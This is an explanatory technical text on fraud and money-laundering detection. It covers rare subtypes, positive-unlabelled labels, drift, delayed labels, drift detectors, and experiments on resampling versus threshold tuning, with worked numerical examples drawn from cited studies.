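A rare class is often a collection of still rarer subtypes. Card fraud includes small test purchases, large orders of electronics and account takeovers, which may have little in common. Researchers call these subtypes small disjuncts, because a learning program would need separate rules to describe them. A bank with 200 confirmed frauds may have only five examples of some schemes and none of others. If a scheme makes up 1% of all fraud, a random sample of 200 frauds has a 13% chance of containing no example of it. In a sample of 50, the chance is 61%.

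Small disjuncts, which are subtypes with few examples, differ from overlap because the classes may be perfectly separable once there are enough examples. Ghosh and colleagues tested this by dividing a line into alternating intervals, which gave each class between one and 16 subtypes with no overlap between the classes. With 16 subtypes per class, the most imbalanced of the small data sets had, on average, fewer than one rare training case per subtype. Even one subtype per class was difficult for networks with a single hidden layer when the rare class was small.

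More data and more layers both helped, whereas extra layers were of almost no use in the experiments on overlap. With 16 times as much data and five hidden layers, the networks handled two subtypes per class at every level of imbalance. They still failed with eight or 16 subtypes, but they had at most 16 units in each layer, and a larger model might have done better. A bank that misses an unusual scheme may therefore need more examples of that scheme, and more fraud cases overall will not help much if most are of a familiar kind.

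### Why laundering looks ordinary

Launderers deliberately make their behaviour overlap with that of legitimate customers, whereas in many fields overlap is an accident of measurement. They keep deposits below reporting limits, give payments plausible descriptions, copy the habits of real businesses and mix criminal money with legitimate income. If a restaurant takes €9,000 a week from diners and adds €1,000 from drug sales, most of the money it deposits is legitimate, and the total may be normal for a restaurant of that size. Overlap also makes launderers hard for anomaly detectors to find, because a launderer who imitates other customers well is not an outlier.

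Each bank also sees only part of the scheme. *Clue-Guided Money Laundering Group Discovery* (Wang and Cao, 2026) describes a shift from isolated accounts to networks that move money through several stages. Suppose a company sends €50,000 to a supplier at a second bank, which pays a consultant at a third, who returns most of the money to the company. Each bank sees two unremarkable business payments, but someone with all three banks' records would see the money travel in a circle. The paper's method starts from a transaction already under suspicion and searches the surrounding accounts for such cycles and chains, with similar amounts at each step.

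Additional features can reduce this kind of overlap. In the two-Gaussian example, suppose the bank obtains a second feature that also separates the classes by two standard deviations and is independent of the first within each class. The distance between the classes grows from 2 to √(2² + 2²), or about 2.83, and the best rule's recall at 0.1% prevalence rises from 0.7% to 15%. Reaching a distance of six would take nine such features in total. A feature does not help if launderers can perfectly imitate how legitimate customers behave on it.

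Features that a criminal does not control are therefore especially valuable. *Tax Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (Bourazas, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that a firm can falsify its own figures but cannot choose what its trading partners report. In the paper's simulation, a third of fraudulent firms could be distinguished only by their connections. Adding network data raised the ROC-AUC from 0.907 to 0.949.

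They also applied the model to 550 firms in the Greek energy market, 37 of them confirmed as non-compliant. They treated each of the 37 in turn as unlabelled and checked how high the model ranked it. Network data raised the ROC-AUC only from 0.964 to 0.975, a difference well within the margin of error. But the model ranked two of the six highest-ranked unlabelled firms highly because of their connections, even though their figures made fraud look less likely. The tax authority has chosen both for inspection, but it is not yet clear whether the model was right.

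Some overlap would remain even if all banks pooled their records. A student who opens an account to receive wages and one who opens it to pass on stolen money can have identical histories on the first day. They differ in what they intend to do, which no database records. Later payments may reveal the difference, but a bank that waits for them cannot stop the first transfer. In simulated data, the programmers decide how much overlap there is.

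### Learning from illicit and unlabelled cases

Positive-unlabelled learning treats labels as a record of which cases have been detected. The "positive" cases are those known to be illicit, and customers without a label may be either illicit or legitimate.

Let c be the probability that an illicit case receives a label. Assume that c is the same for every illicit case and that no legitimate case is ever labelled illicit. A case with features x can then receive a label only if it is illicit and somebody detects it, so

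P(labelled | x) = P(labelled | illicit, x) × P(illicit | x) = c × P(illicit | x).

*Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey, explains that most methods in the field assume that c is constant, which is known as the "selected completely at random" assumption. If it holds, a model trained to predict labels ranks cases in the same order as one trained on the true classes, because multiplying every probability by c doesn't change the order.

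The predicted probabilities are too low. If investigators detect a share c = 40% of laundering, a customer with a true probability of 50% gets a score of 20%. A calibration test against the same labels would not reveal the error, because 20% of such customers are labelled as launderers. A bank that knew c could divide the scores by it or multiply the threshold by it, which would lower a cost-optimal threshold of 3.8% to 1.5%.

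Missing labels also distort measured precision. The earlier detector flagged 400 of 100,000 cases, including 80 of the 100 illicit ones, so its precision was 20% and its recall 80%. If only 40 of the illicit cases, chosen at random, were labelled and the other 60 counted as legitimate, the detector would flag about 32 of the labelled ones. Measured precision would fall to about 8% (32/400), while measured recall would stay at about 80% (32/40). ROC-AUC would also hardly change, because the 60 unlabelled illicit cases would be a tiny share of all cases counted as legitimate.

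Luo, Poursafaei and Liu (2023), in *Towards Improved Illicit Node Detection with Positive-Unlabelled Learning*, observed this on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network. They took 1,165 accounts known to be illicit and as many unlabelled ones, then relabelled a growing number of the illicit accounts as normal. Measured precision and F1 fell well below their true values, while measured recall stayed much closer to its true value. Luo and colleagues see this as support for the assumption that c is constant on Ethereum. But they chose at random which accounts to relabel, so the assumption held by construction. The experiment shows how these measures behave if detection is random, but it doesn't test whether detection is random in practice.

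They also recommend replacing F1 with recall squared divided by the share of cases flagged, which can be calculated without knowing the true precision. This measure is proportional to precision multiplied by recall, so it can compare detectors on the same data. For example, a detector with 80% recall that flags 0.4% of customers scores 0.8²/0.004, or 160, while one with 85% recall that flags 0.6% scores about 120.

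The assumption that no legitimate case is labelled illicit is doubtful for suspicious activity reports (SARs), which record suspicion rather than proof. If a legitimate customer has a probability a of receiving a label, the result becomes

P(labelled | x) = a + (c − a) × P(illicit | x).

The ranking is still correct as long as a is constant and smaller than c. But even a small a can make most of the labels false. If 1,000 of one million customers are launderers and investigators detect 40% of them, they produce 400 correct labels. If they also report one in 1,000 legitimate customers, they add 999 false labels, and only 29% of the labels are correct.

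### When detection depends on the features

Investigators do not find launderers at random. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) calls a constant detection rate unlikely in many situations. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) replaces c with e(x), the probability that an illicit case with features x receives a label. The result is then

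P(labelled | x) = e(x) × P(illicit | x),

and the ranking can be wrong. Suppose that 20% of customers who make many deposits just below a reporting limit are launderers, and investigators detect half of them. Among customers with a newer pattern of cryptocurrency transfers, 50% are launderers, but investigators detect only a tenth. The first group gets a score of 10% and the second 5%, so a model trained on the labels puts the less risky group first.

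An uneven detection rate can still leave the ranking unchanged. The 2018 survey includes the situation where investigators are more likely to label the most obvious illicit cases. If the detection rate e(x) depends only on P(illicit | x) and rises with it, the product of the two also rises with P(illicit | x), so the order stays the same. Measured recall will still be too high, because the labelled cases are easier to find than the hidden ones.

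The hardest problem arises when a bank investigates only the cases that its current detector flags. For all other customers, e(x) is close to zero unless a tip-off or police enquiry brings them to the bank's attention. Suppose that 60 of 100 launderers are among a bank's 400 alerts, and that investigators recognise all 60. The detector's recall is 60%, but the resulting labels put it at 100%. A new detector that also flagged 30 of the other 40 launderers would look worse, because all 30 would count as false alerts. A model trained on these labels learns to miss the same kinds of launderers as the old detector. Where e(x) is zero, the labels contain no information about P(illicit | x), so no algorithm can recover that probability from the labels alone.

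### What the labels can identify

Labels reveal the product of how common fraud is and how often investigators catch it, but not either factor alone. Twenty labels per 1,000 customers could mean that 2% are fraudulent and all are caught, or that 4% are and half escape. Bourazas and colleagues work out how much more a bank can learn by assuming that c is constant and that some cases are almost certainly fraudulent. Let q be the highest probability of a label at any value of x, and suppose the highest true probability of fraud is at least 1 − δ. Then

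q ≤ c ≤ q/(1 − δ), with c no greater than 1.

If q is 0.6 and some firms are certain to be fraudulent, c must be 0.6. If the riskiest firms might have a chance of being fraudulent as low as 75%, c could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8. It is impossible to tell from the labels which assumption is right.

In simulations, Bourazas and colleagues used a Bayesian model, which combines data with prior assumptions and quantifies the remaining uncertainty. Each of the 100 data sets had 400 firms and 45 frauds, 15 of them unlabelled. When frauds were hidden at random, the model ranked firms well, with a ROC-AUC of 0.948. Allowing for missing labels changed the ROC-AUC by at most 0.001 but made the probabilities more accurate. The model still estimated on average that 19% of frauds were unlabelled, when the true share was a third. Its 80% intervals for this share contained the true value in only 47% of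 the data sets.

The results were worse when the least suspicious frauds were most likely to go unrecorded. The ROC-AUC for finding hidden frauds among the unlabelled firms fell from 0.854 to 0.721. Without network data, it fell from 0.763 to 0.578, not much better than guessing. The average estimate of the unlabelled share dropped to 13%, and the intervals contained the true value in 2% of the data sets. Network data partly protected the ranking because, in this simulation, the chance of detection depended only on a firm's own features.

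For the Greek firms, the model estimated that about 14% of fraud was undetected, or roughly five cases, with a 90% interval from 3% to 28%. The tax authority had independently reinspected two of the six highest-ranked unlabelled firms and found both non-compliant. This supports the ranking, though two firms are very few and the authority had already selected all 550 firms as priorities for inspection. The reinspections do little to test the 14% estimate, which is probably too low if inspectors tend to miss the least suspicious firms.

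A bank can get better evidence by investigating a random sample of the customers its detector did not flag, but launderers are so rare that this takes many reviews. In the example with 400 alerts, 40 launderers remain among 99,600 unflagged customers, so investigators would need to review about 2,500 customers for each launderer they find. They could find more by sampling customers with higher scores more often, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. They would still need to check some customers with low scores, because a launderer who successfully imitates ordinary behaviour will have a low score.

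## Theory: drift and late labels

A detector trained on good labels and set to the right threshold can still fail a few months later because criminals or ordinary customers have changed their behaviour. The bank may not notice until new labels arrive.

### Kinds of drift

There are two ways to factor P(x, y), the joint distribution of features x and true classes y that changes under drift:

P(x, y) = P(y) × P(x | y) = P(x) × P(y | x).

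Factoring the joint distribution P(x, y) by class gives prevalence, P(y), and the distribution of features in each class, P(x | y). Factoring it by features gives the mix of cases, P(x), and the probability that a case with given features is illicit, P(y | x).

| Kind of drift | What changes | What stays the same | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior shift | Prevalence | What each class looks like | Police close a market for stolen card numbers, and there is less fraud of the same kinds |
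| Covariate shift | The mix of cases | The risk of a case with given features | A bank launches instant payments, and many customers start using them |
| Change in what the features imply | The risk of a case with given features | Sometimes the mix of cases | Fraudsters switch from buying electronics to buying gift cards |

*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) gives the usual names for two of these changes, "real drift" for a change in P(y | x) and "virtual drift" for a change in P(x). Prior shift normally involves both. If the same kinds of fraud become rarer, every type of payment becomes less risky, and the types that fraudsters favour become less common. The terms are easy to mix up. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) gives holiday shopping as an example of real drift and new fraud tactics as an example of virtual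 drift, but its own definitions suggest the reverse.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) argue in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* that prior shift is a natural assumption when the class causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. Covariate shift is more natural when the features cause the class. Fraud has elements of both, because a thief's intentions determine what he buys, but a website with weak identity checks also attracts thieves.

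### What drift does to a frozen model

Under pure prior shift, recall stays the same if the model and threshold don't change, because illicit cases look as they did before and get the same scores. The false-positive rate and ROC-AUC don't change either, but precision and calibration do. If prevalence falls from 10% to 0.5%, a detector with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate goes from 90% precision to 29%.

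The scores also become too high. A score of 50% means odds of 1 to 1 at the old prevalence. Because the prior odds have fallen from 1/9 to 1/199, the true odds are now 9/199, and the case has a 4.3% chance of being illicit. If a missed crime costs the bank 25 times as much as a false alert, the bank should raise its threshold on the uncorrected scores from 3.8% to 47%.

If recall at a fixed threshold falls, the illicit class itself must have changed, so prior shift cannot be the whole explanation. This makes recall a useful check in data where illicit cases become rarer, as they do in Elliptic's Bitcoin data. But the check needs enough confirmed cases. With only ten frauds, a model whose true recall is 80% will catch six or fewer about 12% of the time. The check can also mislead if investigators have changed which crimes they look for.

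Covariate shift can change prevalence too. Suppose 1% of instant payments and 0.1% of other payments are fraudulent. If instant payments grow from 5% to 30% of the total, prevalence rises from 0.145% to 0.37%, although neither type of payment has become riskier. A model with correct probabilities needs no adjustment. A bank that mistook this for prior shift and applied the prior-odds correction would wrongly raise the score of a typical instant payment from 1% to 2.5%. The frozen model may still be unreliable for instant payments, because its training data contained few of them.

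A change in how the features relate to fraud does more damage. If fraudsters move to gift cards, the probability that a gift-card purchase is fraudulent might rise from 0.1% to 2% while the model still scores it at 0.1%. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch these frauds would also flag every other payment with a score of 0.1% or more. The model has to be retrained on new labels, and its recall will fall until then.

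### Estimating prevalence without labels

If a bank can assume pure prior shift, it can estimate the new prevalence from the share of cases that its detector flags. With prevalence π, recall R and false-positive rate F, this share is f = πR + (1 − π)F, so

π = (f − F) / (R − F).

If the detector with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 1.395% of new payments, the estimated prevalence is (1.395 − 1)/(80 − 1), or 0.5%. Lipton and colleagues extend the method to any number of classes by inverting the confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier assigns cases of each true class to each predicted class. They assume that each class looks as it did before, that every class in the new data also occurs in the training data, and that the matrix can be inverted. With two classes, the matrix can be inverted as long as recall and the false-positive rate differ. The classifier's scores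 do not need to be calibrated.

According to *Recovering Hidden Wildlife–Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026), Forman showed in 2008 that this kind of adjustment can work even when the classifier is poor and positive cases are rare. But the rarer the illicit cases, the more precisely the bank must know its false-positive rate. Suppose the bank believes this rate is 1% when it is really 1.1%. It would then estimate a true prevalence of 10% as 10.1%, but a true prevalence of 0.05% as 0.18%, more than three times the true value. If the false-positive rate were really 0.9%, the estimate at 0.05% prevalence would be below zero.

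The estimate also has random error. In a batch of 10,000 payments with a true prevalence of 0.5%, its standard error is about 0.15 percentage points, even if the bank knows R and F exactly. If the bank measured its recall on only 20 frauds, the uncertainty in R adds a further relative error of about 11%. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) warns that inverting the matrix can amplify small errors in it. Lipton and colleagues give an upper bound on the squared error in the ratio of new to old prevalence. This bound grows quickly as the rarest class in the labelled data gets rarer. For a perfect classifier, cutting that class from 10% to 0.1% of the data multiplies one factor in the bound by 10,000, though actual errors may be much smaller than the bound.

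The other common method is expectation-maximisation (EM), which Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, applied to this problem. It uses the scores themselves:

1. Start with the prevalence in the training data.
2. Correct every new score for the current estimate of prevalence, using the prior-odds formula.
3. Take the average of the corrected scores as the new estimate.
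4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose the detector in the earlier example was trained at 10% prevalence and gives only two scores, 90% for flagged payments and 2.2% for the rest. If it flags 1.395% of new payments, EM's estimate of prevalence falls from 10% to 3.4%, then 1.7%, then 1.2%, and eventually settles at 0.5%, the same answer as before. With a wider range of scores, EM can use information that a count of alerts discards.

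Saerens and colleagues trained a neural network on artificial data with equal classes, then tested it on samples of 1,000 cases. When the true prevalence was 10%, the average estimate was 14.7% with EM and 18.1% with the confusion matrix. Correcting the scores with the EM estimate still raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% obtained with the true prevalence. But an error of almost five percentage points would make the estimate useless for a bank where one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent.

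EM needs well-calibrated scores. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) reports that EM has usually beaten the confusion-matrix method when researchers calibrated the scores carefully first. The paper's own method needs a weaker form of calibration and did better than EM on two sets of images. However, it estimates prevalence by counting the most probable class of each case, which is unlikely to suit fraud. In the earlier two-Gaussian example with heavy overlap, 1,000 of one million payments were illicit, but only 11 payments were more likely to be illicit than legitimate.

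All these methods can fail badly if criminals change their behaviour. Suppose prevalence stays at 0.5%, but a new fraud technique cuts the detector's recall from 80% to 40%. The share of flagged payments falls to 1.195%, and the formula gives a prevalence of 0.25%. The bank would conclude that fraud had halved, although fraud was unchanged and the detector was catching half as much of it.

### Label delay

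Approval, as well as late labels, may delay a new model. *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*, by Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues, describes a transaction system at the bank BGL BNP Paribas where labels typically take 10 days to arrive and a new model takes another 28 days to deploy. The newest training case is therefore at least 38 days old when the model goes into use. If the bank replaced its model every 90 days, that case would be at least 128 days old when the next model took over. If a bank with the same deployment time waited 120 days for card disputes, its newest training case would be at least 148 days old at deployment. Labels for money laundering can take far longer, because a suspicious activity report (SAR) may take years to resolve, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*.

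Recent data also understates fraud when some labels have not yet arrived. If victims report only half of all frauds within 30 days, month-old data will show half the true prevalence, which looks like prior shift even if the true prevalence has not changed. Measured precision will also be too low, as with other missing labels. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026), which presents a detector of payment fraud on an online platform, reviewed 20 accounts that the detector had flagged and found that the platform had since deactivated all of them, many because of later fraud cases. An evaluation based on the labels available at the time of flagging would have counted many correct alerts as false.

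A bank can reduce this bias by comparing periods at the same age. For example, it can compare what it knew about February's payments at the end of March with what it knew about March's payments at the end of April. This works only if victims take about as long to report fraud in both periods.

### How alerts determine the labels

Because investigators check mainly flagged cases, fraud that a detector misses is often labelled as legitimate in its future training data. This feedback loop can persist even when victims report some of the missed fraud. Suppose fraudsters start using a type of payment that the model scores at 1%, below the bank's alert threshold of 3.8%. One in five of these payments is now fraudulent, but none produces an alert, and victims report only a tenth of the frauds. As a result, only 2% of these payments are labelled as fraud in the new training data, and the retrained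 model scores them at 2%, still below the threshold.

The loop can also preserve false alarms. If a bank automatically blocks all purchases from a website that once attracted fraud, it gets no evidence that the website has become safe.

Labels may depend on more than one stage of selection. At the insurer in *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026), investigators examine a small fraction of claims for fraud, and only some of those investigations lead to a laundering investigation. A claim gets the laundering label only if the insurer then sends a suspicious activity report (SAR). A launderer whose claim does not look fraudulent will therefore never be labelled as one.

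### What unlabelled data cannot show

Without recent labels, a bank can monitor only the features of new cases and the scores calculated from them. If P(illicit | x) changes but P(x) does not, the features and scores have the same distribution as before, so no test on them can detect the change, however much data the bank collects. Suppose 100 customers a day buy a €50 gift card. Yesterday five of them were fraudsters, and today 20 are. If the bank's records of the purchases look the same on both days, the bank can detect the increase only from labels.

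*Time to Retrain?* (2024) explains that label-free detectors rely on P(x) and P(y | x) changing together. Criminals have an incentive to prevent this. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) notes that fraudsters can change their methods while keeping the statistical profile of legitimate transactions.

Because fraud is rare, a change in fraudsters' methods is hard to see. If 1,000 of one million payments are fraudulent and every fraudster switches to a new method, at most 0.1% of payments will look different. If customers already make 10,000 gift-card purchases and all 1,000 frauds move there, gift-card purchases will rise by 10%, but an approaching holiday could also cause that rise.

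Estimating precision from the scores does not avoid the problem. If 400 flagged payments have an average score of 20%, about 80 of them should be fraudulent if the model is well calibrated. But the scores would stay the same if legitimate purchases with identical features replaced half of those frauds. Solozobov makes the same criticism of confidence-based performance estimation, a popular method that becomes unreliable when drift damages the model's calibration.

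Deng (2026) proves in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* that older labels do not remove the limit either. A bank might automatically approve some of today's payments based on their features and all the labels that have arrived so far. Everything the bank has observed could be the same whether the approved payments are all legitimate or all fraudulent. It would make the same decision in both cases, so it cannot guarantee any upper bound on today's risk without assuming something about how quickly risk can change.

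Deng's solution combines random checks with an explicit assumption of this kind. Suppose a bank uses random checks that are 60 days old on average to estimate that the fraud rate among approved payments was 0.2%, and assumes that this rate can rise by at most 0.01 percentage points a day. Today's rate could then be as high as 0.8%, plus an allowance for sampling error. The bank cannot confirm the assumed limit from unlabelled data.

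### How drift detectors work

Drift detectors that use labels usually monitor a model's errors. The Drift Detection Method (DDM) works as follows:

1. After each labelled case, update the model's error rate p and its standard error, s = √(p(1 − p)/t), where t is the number of cases so far.
2. Remember the values p_min and s_min from the moment when p + s was lowest.
3. Issue a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min, and start storing new cases.
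4. Declare drift when p + s reaches p_min + 3s_min, then train a new model on the stored cases.

Khan and Sadaoui describe the same two limits in RDDM, a later variant that discards old cases so that it reacts faster.

Like accuracy, the overall error rate is a poor guide when crime is rare. At 0.1% prevalence, a detector with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate makes errors on 1.02% of payments. If it stopped catching any fraud, its error rate would rise only to 1.10%. DDM could miss this complete failure, because if the error rate had reached its lowest point after 10,000 payments, DDM would not declare drift until the rate rose to at least 1.2%.

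ADWIN, introduced by Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, adjusts how much history it keeps. It stores recent results in a window and compares the older part with the newer part at different split points. If their average error rates differ by more than a limit ε, it declares drift and drops older results. The limit is

ε = √(ln(4n/δ) / (2m)), with m = n₀n₁/(n₀ + n₁),

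where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of results in the two parts, n is their total and δ controls the risk of a false alarm. With 10,000 payments in each part and δ = 0.002, the error rates must differ by 4.2 percentage points. Versions of the rule that take account of how rare errors are can detect smaller differences.

A bank could instead apply ADWIN only to confirmed frauds and record whether the model caught each one. This tracks recall directly, but with 100 frauds in each part of the window, recall would have to change by about 36 percentage points for ADWIN to detect it. Waiting for more frauds makes the test more sensitive but adds to the delay from late labels. Aguiar, Krawczyk and Cano (2022), in *A survey on learning from imbalanced data streams*, also warn that false alarms about drift can lead to a model being replaced when it still works well.

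Label-free detectors compare a reference window with a window of recent cases. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) describes the task as testing whether P(x) is the same in both. The simplest methods compare one feature, or the scores, at a time. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The population stability index (PSI) sorts cases into groups and adds up

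(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

over all the groups. A common rule of thumb treats a PSI above 0.2 as a significant change. If fraudsters' move to gift cards raises these purchases from 1% to 1.1% of all payments, the PSI for gift cards against everything else is about 0.0001.

The Discriminative Drift Detector (D3), also described by Khan and Sadaoui, can examine many features together. It labels older cases 0 and newer ones 1, trains a classifier to tell them apart, and signals drift if the classifier's ROC-AUC reaches a chosen threshold between 0.5 and 1. If only 0.1% of payments have changed, even the best possible classifier cannot achieve a ROC-AUC much above 0.501.

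Making these tests more sensitive produces more alarms about harmless changes. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* cites work on supply-chain models in which every Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice. After each alarm, investigators must label some of the new cases to find out whether the risk has changed. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) points out that false alarms waste this effort, which a bank could have used to check cases at random.

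## Experiments on resampling, class weights and thresholds

Many researchers respond to class imbalance by resampling, changing the training data so that illicit cases make up a larger share. Others give illicit cases more weight in training or change the threshold for flagging a case. In most experiments with the strongest models, resampling gave no benefit beyond that of a well-chosen threshold. However, some weaker models, including small neural networks, rank cases better after resampling.

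### How the remedies work

Undersampling deletes legitimate cases at random, and random oversampling duplicates illicit ones. Both inflate the scores without adding information about what fraud looks like. A model trained on hundreds of copies of the same few frauds may also learn their accidental details.

SMOTE adds invented illicit cases. It takes a known fraud x_i, picks one of its five nearest neighbours among the other known frauds, x_j, and places a new fraud at a random point on the line between them:

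x_new = x_i + λ(x_j − x_i), with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1.

Suppose the first fraud is a card's second payment of the day, for €200, and its neighbour is a card's tenth, for €600. If λ is 0.25, the new fraud has an amount of 200 + 0.25 × 400 = €300 and is payment number 2 + 0.25 × 8 = 4 of the day. SMOTE ignores legitimate payments when it creates this synthetic fraud. If many customers make a fourth payment of around €300, the synthetic fraud will resemble those payments and add to the overlap.

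Generative oversampling trains a neural network to produce new frauds. *Fraud Is Not Just Rarity* (Giusti, Casu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common type, the VAE-GAN. An encoder compresses each real fraud into a short list of numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the fraud from that list. A discriminator is trained to distinguish real frauds from rebuilt ones, while the decoder is trained to produce frauds that the discriminator classifies as real. After training, the decoder turns random numbers into new frauds, which need not lie on straight lines between real ones. However, Giusti and colleagues found that the new frauds tend to cluster around the main type of fraud and can miss unusual types. The method would therefore be of little help to a bank that has too few examples of a rare scheme.

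Class weights multiply each illicit case's contribution to the training loss without changing the data. With a weight of w, the score that minimises the log loss has odds w times the true odds. Developers often set w to the ratio of legitimate to illicit cases. If that ratio is 578, a payment with a true fraud probability of 0.1% gets a score of about 37%. Including each fraud 578 times in the training data would have the same effect on the average loss.

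To tune a threshold, the developer holds back some labelled cases, called a validation set, tries a series of thresholds on the model's scores for those cases, and keeps the one that does best on a chosen measure, such as F1 or total cost. This changes neither the data nor the model.

### The public card-fraud data

Researchers have tried all these remedies on the public card dataset released by the payment company Worldline and a research group at the Université Libre de Bruxelles, and hosted on Kaggle. It covers 284,807 payments by European cardholders, 492 of them fraudulent, over two days in September 2013, which is too short a period to study drift.

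Musayev (2026), in *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*, compared the remedies on this data, using separate cases to train each model, choose its threshold and measure its F1. A random forest with no remedy and the default threshold of 0.5 did best, with an F1 of 0.861. Tuning the threshold gave 0.859, and SMOTE with tuning gave 0.838. Class weights with tuning lowered F1 by 0.017. These losses are no larger than the typical variation between test sets, so they are weak evidence that SMOTE or class weights harm random forests.

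SMOTE hurt logistic regression more, lowering its F1 by 0.092, but it helped gradient boosting. With SMOTE and tuning, boosting's F1 rose from 0.589 to 0.842, whereas tuning alone added only 0.057. PR-AUC rose from 0.534 to 0.792, so the ranking itself improved. But without SMOTE, the boosting model had a ROC-AUC of only 0.791, while logistic regression reached 0.973 on the same payments. Something had probably gone wrong in the boosting model's training, and better settings might have fixed it as well as SMOTE did. The boosting model trained with SMOTE also needed a threshold of 0.984, because oversampling had inflated its scores.

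The random forest had little to gain from threshold tuning because the default of 0.5 was already close to the best threshold for F1. F1 equals twice the number of frauds caught, divided by the number of cases flagged plus the total number of frauds. Flagging one more payment with fraud probability p adds 2p to the numerator, on average, and 1 to the denominator, which raises F1 only if 2p is greater than the current F1. If the scores are well calibrated, the best threshold is therefore half the best achievable F1. For an F1 of 0.861 that is 0.43, and Musayev's tuning chose 0.42 on average. On a harder problem, where the best achievable F1 is 0.4, the best threshold would be 0.2 and the default would miss many frauds.

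All these scores may be too high for a detector facing new attacks, because Musayev split the payments at random rather than by time.

### Forty-five other tasks

Musayev then repeated the experiment on 45 other classification tasks, which had between 1.5 and 178 common cases for every rare one. The table shows the average change in F1 compared with the same type of model trained on the original data and used with a threshold of 0.5.

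| Model | Threshold tuning alone | SMOTE and threshold tuning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Logistic regression | +0.044 | +0.005 |
| Random forest | +0.101 | +0.092 |
| Gradient boosting | +0.057 | +0.036 |
| Neural network | +0.035 | +0.170 |

The random forest, which gained nothing from tuning on the card data, gained the most here. The paper's text gives its lead over the next model as "44 F1 points", but the difference between 0.101 and 0.057 is about 4.4 points. Musayev concludes that a finding from one data set may not hold on others, even if the experiment was careful.

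Averaged over all four models, SMOTE with tuning raised F1 by 0.076 and tuning alone raised it by 0.059. Both improved F1 in 138 of 180 combinations of task and model. SMOTE's higher average comes entirely from the neural networks. On the other three models, tuning alone raised F1 by 0.067, class weights with tuning by 0.055, and SMOTE with tuning by 0.044.

The tasks are a poor stand-in for fraud. Thirty are synthetic, and the other 15 come from just three sources: handwritten digits, breast cancer and wine. F1 also gives precision and recall equal weight, which seldom reflects what false alerts and missed crimes cost a bank.

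Tuning helped most when common cases outnumbered rare ones by 15 to 40 to 1, adding 0.120 to F1 on average. Beyond 100 to 1, it added only 0.045. Musayev suggests that tuning did not improve the random forest on the card-fraud data because very imbalanced validation sets contain too few rare cases to choose a threshold reliably. However, tuning improved the other three models on the same data by about as much as in the 45 tasks. A better explanation is that the random forest's F1 was already high.

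Musayev found almost no correlation between calibration error and the gain in F1 from tuning the threshold (r = −0.087), despite expecting tuning to help most where the scores were badly calibrated. This may be because even perfectly calibrated scores need a threshold well below 0.5 to maximise F1 when the best achievable F1 is low.

### Better ranking or only a different threshold

Researchers who propose new versions of SMOTE nearly always report success. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 69 studies that each proposed a method for imbalanced data, 68 of which ranked their own method first. In published comparisons that had a winner, the new method beat SMOTE 79.0% of the time. But of the 71 experimental studies in the review, about half chose settings after looking at results on the test data, only one compared its method with simple class weights,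 and only three compared theirs with a moved threshold.

Independent tests show a smaller advantage. In the largest, Kovács (2019) compared 85 oversampling methods on 104 data sets, and the best beat plain SMOTE by less than 0.01 in ROC-AUC. Compared with no resampling, SMOTE raised the average ROC-AUC of decision trees from 0.812 to 0.881. Changing the threshold cannot raise ROC-AUC, so this gain is the strongest evidence for rebalancing, though Kovács did not test strong ensembles such as gradient boosting.

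In *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?*, Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022) tested SMOTE and threshold tuning with seven types of model on 73 data sets. SMOTE raised the average ROC-AUC of a simple neural network from 0.673 to 0.804. It also raised the network's F1 from 0.188 to 0.411, while tuning the threshold raised it only to 0.303. For CatBoost, the strongest model, SMOTE left ROC-AUC almost unchanged (0.887 against 0.889). CatBoost's F1 rose from 0.444 to 0.529 with SMOTE and to 0.532 with a tuned threshold, so the two remedies were about equally effective by this measure. Even with SMOTE, the neural network had a much lower ROC-AUC than CatBoost without it.

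The experiments do not establish why neural networks benefit from balanced data. One possibility is that training on unbalanced data stops too soon. Musayev's networks stopped training once their results on held-back cases no longer improved, and some may have stopped during the early neglect of the rare class that Mustapha and colleagues observed. Balanced data would avoid this problem, but longer training might too.

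Elor and Averbuch-Elor also offer a reason why earlier studies were so favourable to SMOTE. SMOTE and its variants clearly improved every type of model when they chose the settings by looking at the test results, but the gain for the strongest models disappeared when they used separate validation data instead.

Intharah and colleagues ran their own benchmark, with six types of model on 106 data sets. The share of the 636 combinations in which SMOTE beat no resampling depended heavily on the measure:

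| Measure | Share of combinations in which SMOTE did better |
|---|---:|
| Geometric mean of the two classes' recalls | 83.5% |
| F1 | 61.8% |
| ROC-AUC | 49.7% |
| PR-AUC | 34.3% |

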